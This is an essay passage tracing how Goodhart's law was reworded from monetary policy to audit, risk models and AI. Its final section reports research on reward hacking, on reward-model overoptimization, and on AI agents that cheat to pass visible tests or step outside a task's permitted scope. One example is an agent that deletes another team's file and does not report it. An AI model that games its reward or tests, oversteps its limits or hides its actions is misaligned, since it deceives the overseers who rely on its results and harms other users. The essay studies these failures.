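Few people in Britain can have read the Reserve Bank of Australia's conference volume, but a 1981 collection edited by Anthony Courakis reprinted Goodhart's paper, as did Goodhart's own book of essays in 1984. The £M3 targets were in trouble by then, which made his quip timely. David Smith used the law in *The Rise and Fall of Monetarism* (1987) to criticise the Thatcher government for running policy by targets for broad and narrow money. Goodhart wrote in his memoir that the quip seemed to "lead a life of its own" once the British press had picked it up.

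By 1990 the law had reached *Pears Cyclopaedia*, a one-volume British reference book. According to a web page about the law by the Cambridge mathematician Michael McIntyre (McIntyre (2000)), the entry was about finance and explained the law by saying that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. One financial wording of the law holds that once a government tries to regulate a set of financial assets, they become "unreliable as indicators of economic trends". This already differs from Goodhart's sentence, because it says that an indicator fails and it drops "tend to". It describes the corset rather well, but it fits 1971 less well because the authorities removed controls that year.

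### Hoskin on accountability

Hoskin's chapter, *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, is about how people came to be answerable for numbers. He stated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and called it one of the overriding laws of the age. He thought the rule seemed inescapable because it followed from accountability, which he regarded as a modern invention.

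Hoskin's evidence was historical. He traced accountability to the combination of written examinations with numerical marks, and found the phrase in his title in Britain around 1800. This kind of history can explain why institutions began to set numerical targets, but Hoskin would have needed to track many measures over time to show that every such target makes its measure worse.

Hoskin kept Goodhart's name for the law but reworded nearly all of the sentence, changing "regularity" to "measure" and "pressure for control purposes" to "target". Hoskin also changed "any" to "every" and dropped the qualifier "tend to".

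### Strathern on universities

Strathern took the law from Hoskin. Her article, "Improving ratings", is an anthropologist's comment on what people then called the audit explosion, the spread of procedures for checking how well institutions perform. The famous sentence is on page 308: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Strathern credited Hoskin with calling this Goodhart's law, and described Goodhart's own observation as being about instruments of monetary control that led people to invent other devices. Her description is closer to the explanation in *Pears* than to the 1975 sentence.

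The more people expect a 2.1, she wrote in the next sentence, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances". (A 2.1, or upper second, is the second-highest class of British degree.) If 30 of 100 candidates have at least a 2.1, an employer who requires one cuts the list to 30, but if 80 have one, the list only shrinks to 80. This can happen without cheating or easier marking, for example because students worked harder. The grade would then be worse for choosing between graduates but just as good for counting how many had reached the standard, so whether the measure has failed depends on its purpose.

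The rest of her argument is mostly about how students and universities are examined. A blog post, Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, quotes her at greater length, including her account of a 1792 proposal at Cambridge to mark every examination answer numerically so that examiners could rank the candidates. She then turned to two exercises of the 1990s that examined the universities themselves. Teaching Quality Assessment looked at each department's teaching arrangements, not at what its students knew. The Research Assessment Exercise did rate research, but it also gave credit for a good "research culture", which she compared to giving candidates marks for bringing their pencils.

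Strathern's complaint that the teaching assessors were looking at the wrong thing may well be right, but it is a poor example of her sentence. A measure can only cease to be good if it was good to begin with, and assessors may never have learned much about learning from reviewing teaching arrangements. The first wages of American job trainees were also a poor measure before any centre tried to improve its figures.

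### Danielsson's version for risk models

The financial economist Jon Danielsson reworded the law differently in *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2000), as "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes". He added a corollary that a risk model breaks down "when used for its intended purpose". He kept Goodhart's subject, a relation between variables, and dropped only the hedge.

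He also proposed a mechanism. Banks commonly summarise their risk as value-at-risk, here the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The models estimate it from past prices and assume that banks' responses to the estimates don't affect prices. During the Russian crisis of 1998, the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40. If estimated risk rises in proportion, a bank that was exactly at its limit is now at two and a half times the limit, and has to sell 60% of its holding to return to it. When many banks with similar models and limits do this together, prices fall further and buyers disappear. The models are fitted to data from calm years, when this did not happen.

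This is a better account of why a relation should fail than Goodhart or Strathern offered. The evidence comes from two crises, the one in 1998 and the crash of October 1987, when institutions using a hedging method called portfolio insurance all tried to make the same trades. Danielsson also tested standard models on prices from the 1990s. If a model were accurate, losses would exceed its estimate on about 25 of 2,500 days. With one common model, the number ranged from about 9 to about 55, depending on the asset and on how much past data he used. These errors are evidence against the models, but they support the law only if the models had been more accurate before anyone relied on them.

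The corollary was too strong for Danielsson's own argument. In the same paper he wrote that risk models are reliable in stable periods and that banks benefit from hedging, which is surely part of the models' intended purpose. Danielsson (2001), a revised version, changed the corollary to say that a risk model breaks down "when used for regulatory purposes", and the published article of 2002 kept this wording. The new wording fits 1998 better than 1987, when, as he acknowledged, regulation played no direct role.

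### The wordings side by side

The universal reading in the last row is the claim that many people now take the law to make.

| | What fails | What triggers it | How it fails | How strongly it is asserted | Evidence that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's sentence | A relation seen in past data | Pressure on the relation for control | It collapses | "Will tend to" | British money equations; a comparison of countries without figures |
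| Campbell's law on corruption | A social indicator | Use in social decisions | It comes under pressure to be corrupted | More use, more pressure | Cases he called mostly anecdotal |
| Campbell's law on distortion | The process being monitored | Use in social decisions | People's work changes for the worse | More use, more likely | Largely the same cases |
| Popular version | A measure | Becoming a target | It is no longer good | No qualification | A remark about degree classes; a history of examinations and audit |
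| Universal reading | Every measure used in decisions | Use alone | It becomes a target, then fails | Always | None of its own |

### From a relation to a measure

Replacing the relation with a measure is easy to defend when the measure stands for something else. Officials watched broad money because it was related to spending. When that relation broke, broad money became a bad indicator of spending, so Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's describe the same event.

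Goodhart's formulation and the popular version do not cover all the same cases. In Steele's wedding-ring example, the relation breaks although nobody has set a target for rings or used them to judge anyone's work. Strathern's word "measure", by contrast, draws attention to the accuracy of the record. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, studied officials who moved spending between categories to make the totals look better. They treat this as an effect of Goodhart's law but point out that the word "gaming" does not appear in his formulation. Such cases, which the popular version makes central, are really Campbell's subject.

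The rewording also replaces "control" with "target", which means something slightly different. The Bank of England tried to use the money equation for control before it had a published target, while the Bundesbank had a target for 24 years and often let money growth miss it.

### From "tend to" to a plain statement

Without "tend to", a single regularity that survives being used for control is enough to refute the law. Hoskin and Strathern both left the words out, and so did Goodhart in his memoir, a few months after Strathern's article appeared. Steele suspected that Goodhart had overstated the original for effect, and read it as advice to interpret statistical regularities with the utmost caution, which is sensible even if most regularities survive.

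Goodhart's hedge is evidently easy to drop. Hood and Piotrowska quote him as writing that a regularity "will start to collapse", where the 1984 text has "tend to". But they include the hedge in their own summary of the law, writing that important administrative numbers "tend to be gamed out of meaningfulness".

### From less accurate to no good

Strathern's phrase "ceases to be a good measure" is milder than Goodhart's "collapse", and a measure that is no longer good may still be adequate. But people often quote the sentence as a reason to abandon a measure altogether. Campbell's comparative wording doesn't support that. Neither does Strathern's next sentence, which readers don't see when her slogan is quoted alone. In it, the 2.1 gradually becomes "poorer" as a measure.

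A measure can get worse without becoming useless, as an invented example shows. A charity wants to expand the 10 of 100 tutoring centres where pupils learn most. It cannot observe learning directly, so it uses gains in test scores. Learning averages 50 points per centre, with a standard deviation of 10, and both learning and score gains follow a bell curve. At first the correlation between the two is 0.8. Then the centres find out how the charity chooses, some drill their pupils for the test, and the correlation falls to 0.6.

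| Correlation with learning | Average learning in the ten chosen centres | Chance that the higher-scoring of two centres is the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 64 | 80% |
| 0.6 | about 60.5 | 70% |
| 0 (choosing at random) | 50 | 50% |

The charity keeps three quarters of what it gained by using the scores, even though the share of the variation in learning that they account for falls from 64% to 36%. It should look for a better indicator and keep using the scores until it finds one.

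A correlation does not measure any harm done by the drilling. If drilling lowers learning by 4 points at every centre, the ten chosen centres average 56.5. That is still better than a random choice among untested centres, but pupils at the other ninety have lost 4 points and gained nothing. Whether the scheme is worthwhile then depends on how many pupils the expansion reaches. Because every centre loses the same amount, the correlation stays at 0.6. Campbell needed two laws because an indicator can remain useful for choosing while its use does damage.

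Bias can also matter less when it stays constant. Suppose a government department spends £100 million on administration and, when ministers demand savings, relabels £10 million as something else. The reported cost falls by 10%, although nothing has been saved. But if the department relabels the same £10 million every year, later changes in the reported figure are real. Hood and Piotrowska make the related point that figures from before and after the pressure began are hard to compare, and that the problem recurs whenever the pressure changes.

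### Does every measure become a target?

None of these authors wrote that every measure becomes a target. Strathern's sentence begins with "when", and Hoskin's "every" covers only measures that have become targets. The universal reading also requires that every measure become a target, which is false. For instance, the Bank of England's forecasts of demand for banknotes guided its printing orders without becoming targets.

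Strathern came closest to the premise in her history of examinations. Once people could measure human performance, she wrote, "targets could be set and aimed for", and such targets become enticing. This explains why measures of people's work often become targets, but it doesn't show that they must.

Later writers have been less careful. In *Nature* in 2016, Mario Biagioli wrote that all metrics of scientific evaluation "are bound to be abused", and cited Goodhart's law. A glossary entry for researchers, titled *Goodhart's law*, defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. This definition doesn't require a target. McIntyre compared the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics on the grounds that measuring a system disturbs it, though he qualified this with "usually".

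The new wording has also changed how people tell the old story. British bankers in the early 1970s had no monetary target to meet, but Radix UK's article on big data describes them changing their behaviour to please their superiors and meet one. The article also says there "appears to be no escape" from the law.

### The case for the short form

People normally read proverbs as generalizations that allow exceptions. Read that way, Strathern's sentence is a fair warning to anyone about to attach rewards to a number. People also remember it better than Campbell's.

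Goodhart did not object to the rewording either. In his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, he described Strathern as restating the same concept and credited Hoskin with illustrating how it applied more broadly. He added that other people, not he, had turned the remark into a serious part of social science. His approval is not further evidence that measures usually fail.

Some readers still take the claim to have no exceptions. Unintended Consequences quotes the economist Noah Smith, who called even Goodhart's hedged sentence "obviously false". Smith pointed out that populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease, and that the relation held after governments began promoting hand-washing to reduce disease. This doesn't refute Goodhart, who wrote "tend to", but it suggests that we should expect a relation to survive when, as with washing and germs, the cause works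 whatever the government's reasons for encouraging it. Smith accepted the narrower wording about financial assets and thought it would hold whenever the government's policy was effective, which is the thermostat argument again.

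## 2016 to 2026: how arguments about AI use the two laws

In 2016 the AI researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that got high scores in a racing video game without completing the course. It had learned to play by reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries many actions and comes to favour those that earn a numerical reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites the program as an example of what a badly specified reward can do.

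When designers cannot compute what they want, they reward something that usually goes with it, which AI researchers call a proxy. The proxy is a target from the start of training, whereas it is debatable whether anyone was targeting the British money figure in 1971. For AI, the only open question is whether a proxy must fail once it is a target.

### Illustration, premise and proof

AI researchers usually quote Strathern's wording, but for different purposes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) open *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* with it, call it an adage, and then measure how far one kind of proxy can be optimized before it becomes misleading. They use the sentence to name their subject, and their measurements don't depend on it.

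*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) offers the same wording as an explanation. The paper surveys reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality. Later the system produces unfamiliar kinds of answers, whose scores depend mostly on superficial features. The survey attributes this pattern to Goodhart's law, but the law only restates that targeted measures fail. The unfamiliar answers and the score's dependence on superficial features explain the pattern, and a researcher could check both without using the law.

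*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the law as a premise in an argument about risk. It argues that a trained system does not fully meet its learning objective, that this objective is at best a proxy for what people want, and that strong optimisation can break the link between the proxy and what people want. The paper quotes Strathern's wording for the last step, but supports it with mathematical work in which the result depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Optimisation stays useful under some distributions, so the premise is weaker than Strathern's wording.

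*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) comes closest to the universal reading, and it offers a proof. Its theorem implies that a sufficiently capable agent will bring about a catastrophe if it maximises a proxy for what its designers want, unless they can convey an astronomical amount of information about their goals. Ignoring the proxy altogether would produce a better outcome. The paper presents this as a formal version of Strathern's sentence, but the theorem is narrower. It covers every proxy of a practical size only when the agent is very capable, whereas Strathern's sentence sets no condition on capability. A second theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, limits the result further by showing that some proxy, however little information it contains, will improve on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough.

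El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote both Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's, then treat the law as a hypothesis that holds under some conditions and fails under others. For one range of cases, they conclude that "Goodhart's law does not hold". *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses the name for the idea that optimising a proxy "can lead to undesirable outcomes", which hardly anyone would dispute.

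### Four mechanisms with one name

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that causes a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Like Goodhart, they describe the collapse of a statistical relationship, but with optimisation as the cause instead of control. They describe four ways it can happen, which Garrabrant had distinguished in an earlier discussion.

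The regressional variant comes from ordinary measurement error. A captain who picks a quiz team by a short test will pick people who know a lot, but also people who guessed well that day. The team will do worse in the next quiz than its test scores suggest, though still better than a team picked at random.

In the extremal variant, selection moves into a range where the old relation no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who learned from ordinary days how readings relate to damage will then underestimate the damage from a storm.

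The causal variant arises when the person using the measure changes the system by acting on it. A company might use a model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, and then build so many that they slow the wind.

In the adversarial variant, other people with their own goals respond to the measure. For example, British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

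Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody can avoid the regressional variant with an inexact measure. That gives it the best claim to being universal, but it is also the mildest of the four. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve, then

expected goal = score × (variance of goal) / (variance of goal + variance of error)

with the goal and the score both measured from their averages. When the two variances are equal, an option that scores 10 points above average is on average 5 points better than average, and one that scores 20 is 10 points better. The score exaggerates, but a higher score is still always better. So the one effect that accompanies every imperfect measure gives no reason to stop using it.

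The British breakdown of 1971 most resembles the causal variant, since the authorities changed the rules under which banks set deposit rates. The match is loose, because the windmill builders break the relation by using it, whereas the Bank broke it through a reform made for other reasons. The corset, the later penalty on growing deposits, fits the adversarial variant, since banks found ways around it.

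Nearly all of Campbell's cases are adversarial, and Manheim and Garrabrant connect his law with the adversarial variant in a note. But the model they label "Campbell's Law" leaves out incentives. In it, people with their own aims exploit a choice that the regulator was going to make anyway. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the regulator rewards people for the number, which describes the Texarkana contractors and the Soviet factories better.

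Most of the mathematics that AI researchers have published under Goodhart's name is about the extremal and regressional variants. The extremal variant has no counterpart in either man's evidence. Nobody caused broad money to fail by pushing it to an extreme, and police clearance rates became misleading at ordinary values. Neither man's law describes the regressional variant, which appears in their material only as a rival explanation, for instance when a central bank picks the aggregate with the luckiest record, or when a programme enrols the children who did worst on a first test.

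Manheim and Garrabrant noted that people have interpreted Goodhart's law so widely that it is perhaps "ambiguous what the term means". They also noted that their own categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas originally discussed.

### Goodhart's model of people who game a prediction

Goodhart returned to the problem in 2023 with the financial economist Christopher Hennessy. They quote the 1975 sentence, including the words "tend to", and apply it to equations that predict people's behaviour from data those people can alter, such as those lenders use to score credit applicants.

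In their model, a statistician fits an equation to honest records of past cases and publishes the equation. Future applicants know the equation and can alter their data at a cost. Each applicant chooses the alteration with the largest gain in predicted outcome after subtracting the cost.

Suppose that a lender's records give

score = 40 + 2x

where x is the savings on an applicant's bank statement, in thousands of pounds. Applicants can borrow money from relatives just before the statement date. Let the cost of adding *a* thousand pounds, measured in points of score, be a²/2, so that each further thousand is harder to find than the last. An applicant gains 2a points and pays a²/2. The difference is greatest when a is 2, so every applicant adds £2,000, whatever their true savings. The table follows someone who really has £10,000.

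| | Honest data | Altered data, old equation | Altered data, corrected equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 40 + 2x | 40 + 2x | 36 + 2x |
| Savings shown (£ thousand) | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Score | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| Cost to the applicant | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The old equation makes every score 4 points too high. The lender can work this out beforehand and lower the constant by 4, after which the equation predicts exactly as well as it did on honest data. Applicants still borrow from their relatives, because anyone who stopped would score 56, losing 4 points to save a cost of 2. They all bear that cost even though the borrowing doesn't mislead the lender.

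The correction takes another form if the cost depends on the percentage by which people exaggerate. Let the cost be a²/(2x), so that adding £2,000 is easier for someone who already has £50,000 than for someone who has £5,000. If the published slope is *b*, an applicant now adds b times their true savings. Richer applicants add more, and changing the constant cannot undo that. The lender needs a slope that satisfies

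2 = b + b²

which gives b = 1. Applicants who face the equation 40 + x double their savings on paper, and the person with £10,000 scores 40 + 20 = 60, as before.

Hennessy and Goodhart turn this into a general procedure. For each candidate equation, the statistician alters the old records as people would have if they had faced that equation, then chooses the equation that best fits its altered records. This is the sort of remedy Lucas had recommended, because it uses the costs people face to work out how they would respond to a new rule.

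The corrected equation predicts as well as the original only under demanding conditions. The old records must be honest, and the link between true savings and repayment must stay the same. The statistician must also know what each alteration costs, and those costs must be the same for everyone. Suppose half the applicants have no relatives to borrow from. Lowering the constant by 2 makes the average score right, but applicants who borrow from relatives then score 2 points too high and the others 2 points too low. Hennessy and Goodhart mention related work by Frankel and Kartik in which such differences between people make the error impossible to remove.

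With percentage costs, there may be no solution. If the lender also counts debts against applicants, and they can hide debts at the same kind of cost, a heavier penalty makes them hide more, so no published slope can reproduce a true effect stronger than a quarter of a point per thousand pounds of debt.

Even a lender who makes no correction can reduce the problem. Statisticians often shrink an equation's slopes to keep it from fitting the accidents of old data too closely, and smaller slopes also give people less reason to cheat. But a statistician who cares only about accuracy will shrink them too little, because the applicants bear the cost of cheating. Averaging several equations also helps. If one equation uses only savings and another only income, each with a slope of 2 and the same costs as before, either alone leads applicants to spend 2 points on manipulation. The average of the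 two equations has a slope of 1 for savings and 1 for income, so applicants spend half a point manipulating each, or 1 point in total.

The paper is theoretical and does not study an actual lender, but it shows Goodhart treating his own law as an effect that a statistician can sometimes calculate and correct. The old equation fails, as the 1975 sentence predicts, and a new one does the same job. The method is weaker for AI because it assumes known costs. A designer cannot estimate how hard a trick would be if nobody has thought of it yet, whereas a lender can guess what it takes to borrow from a relative.

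### How far to trust a reward model

Companies often train language models with a proxy for human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The company then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far answers can be optimised against a reward model before they get worse. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They trained and checked smaller reward models on 100,000 labels from the large one, then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models. As optimisation increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

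One of their methods was simply to generate n answers to a question and keep the one that the proxy liked best. Its distance from ordinary behaviour has a standard measure called the KL divergence, which for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n. They found that the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

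| Answers generated | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 answers is worse than choosing from 1,400, but still far better than taking the first answer. Engineers would therefore benefit from knowing where the peak lies. Gao and colleagues proposed their curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it at up to 60,000. They also found that larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing.

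The gold model stood in for human judgment, so the experiment shows how one model's scores diverge from another's. People's judgments may differ from both. As Gao and colleagues pointed out, regressional error alone would let the gold score keep rising if the errors were well behaved, so the fall in that score shows that regressional error was not the only problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, which the earlier study had not pinned down. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

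√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL divergence that the designer allows and M is the number of comparisons. They then repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale, with up to 300,000 comparisons from a reward model of 70 billion parameters, and the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling on the gain by about 41%. That is a poor return on a thousand times as much data, but it means that the breaking point of a proxy is partly a matter of how much its makers spent on it.

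### When the goal keeps rising

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same question mathematically, without any particular AI system in mind. They write the measure as the goal plus an error, and suppose that someone keeps only the options with the highest scores. The result depends heavily on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Human heights have a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy one. If the error has a light tail, an extremely high score probably reflects a good option with a bit of luck, but if the error has a heavy tail and the goal does not, such a score is almost certainly the result of an enormous error.

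They give rough thresholds for how selective one can safely be. With a measure whose correlation with the goal is 0.99, keeping fewer than about the top 14% of options can be harmful if the error has a heavy tail. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, their formula implies that the measure remains useful for choosing among the best options until one keeps fewer than roughly one in 50 billion. The correlation is the same in both cases, so it can't show which threshold applies.

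Kwa and colleagues applied this idea to the training of language models. Designers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, hoping to limit the effect of the reward model's errors. When those errors have a heavy tail, the penalty does not guarantee this. A model can earn an enormous reward while staying very close to its original behaviour and becoming no more useful, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". When the errors have a light tail and are independent of the goal, relaxing the penalty lets usefulness rise without limit.

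Kwa and colleagues then examined two openly available reward models, partly by scoring tens of thousands of pieces of text, and found the rewards mostly consistent with a light tail. A light tail would not by itself explain why the gold score fell in the earlier work by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent of the goal.

One of their examples shows why this matters. True quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The measure is exact for options more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the middling options in between, its error has a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. Even so, nearly all the highest scores go to middling options with large positive errors, so the expected quality of the chosen option never rises above 1, however selective the choice.

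Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied errors that depend on the goal and distinguished four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure keeps tracking the goal, and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure tracks the goal less and less among the top options, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
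| Weak | The goal stays short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The benign case complicates the popular version. The measure does stop being a good guide to which of the remaining options is better, as Strathern claimed, but choosing by it still works. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that this happens when the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. If the goal has a variance of 4 and an independent error has a variance of 1, options that score above a very high threshold on the measure achieve about 80% of that threshold on the goal.

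They also constructed a strong case, in which bad options tend to have the largest errors. The average option has a goal value of 1, and the worst possible value is 0. For one setting of the error, options that score above 10 have an expected goal value of roughly 0.01. A lighter tail makes the expected value fall faster in this construction, so the rule that heavy tails are dangerous is also unreliable when errors depend on the goal.

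A 2022 theorem by Joar Skalse and others seems closer to the universal reading. They called a pair of rewards unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise one while lowering the other. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, any non-trivial pair of this kind must rank all ways of behaving in the same order. Almost every imperfect proxy can therefore go wrong somewhere. But the theorem concerns only what is possible, and a training run may improve both the proxy and the goal for a long time without coming near changes that raise one and lower the other.

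### Agents that cheat

The newest evidence comes from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end of the range, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

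The individual figures are imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs. But an error of that size could not explain the nearly eightyfold difference between the best and worst models. They faced the same scenarios, so the difference must come from the models themselves. The popular version of Goodhart's law mentions only the measure and the target, so it gives no reason to expect this difference.

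Gray Swan also counts behaviour that has little to do with measures. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. This is cheating in the sense of crossing a boundary, but the agent did free up the space, and the figure for free space was correct.

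Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that all five of the leading models it tested for hacking skill cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counted an action as cheating if the agent went outside the task's permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. It used an automated monitor that may have missed some cases. Each model cheated at least once, but not necessarily on every task.

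Neither set of tests shows what the same agents would have done with no score to reach. Experiments can come closer to isolating a cause. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When he told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted cheated at a rate of 94%. The habit carried over to new problems, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents with an accepted cheat in their earlier record and 32% among those whose record had been empty.

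In Vaid's experiments, rejecting a cheat did little to prevent more cheating: 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. In New York, by contrast, false passes almost disappeared once teachers from other schools marked the exams. The two findings are compatible because New York took away the markers' opportunity to raise a score, whereas in the experiments the rejected work stayed visible and the next agent could see how to cheat.

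### What the name adds

None of these results depends on anything that Goodhart or Campbell observed. The curve for reward models is based on gold scores, the theorems on their assumptions, and the finding about the spread of cheating on randomised comparisons of a kind that Campbell asked for but rarely had. The results also do not support the 1970s claims, because a reward model's failure when somebody picks the highest-scoring of 60,000 answers is not evidence about what British depositors did in 1972.

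Using the name "Goodhart's law" for AI failures puts one label on problems with different remedies. Training a reward model on more comparisons can make it more accurate, but it will not stop an agent from deleting another team's file. The name also implies, as Strathern's wording does, that every proxy fails. A designer who believes this has no reason to look for the point at which a particular proxy fails, and finding that point was Gao and colleagues' most useful contribution.

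AI researchers have the most to gain from Campbell's work, which they cite less often than Goodhart's. He wrote about people who know which number counts and can alter it, a description that fits a cheating agent far better than a bank depositor. The literature that followed him also contains tested methods. Klein and colleagues checked Texan scores against a second, unrewarded test, and Gao and colleagues later used a gold model in the same way. Keeping test questions private, as Gray Swan does to keep them out of models' training data, would have helped in Texarkana.
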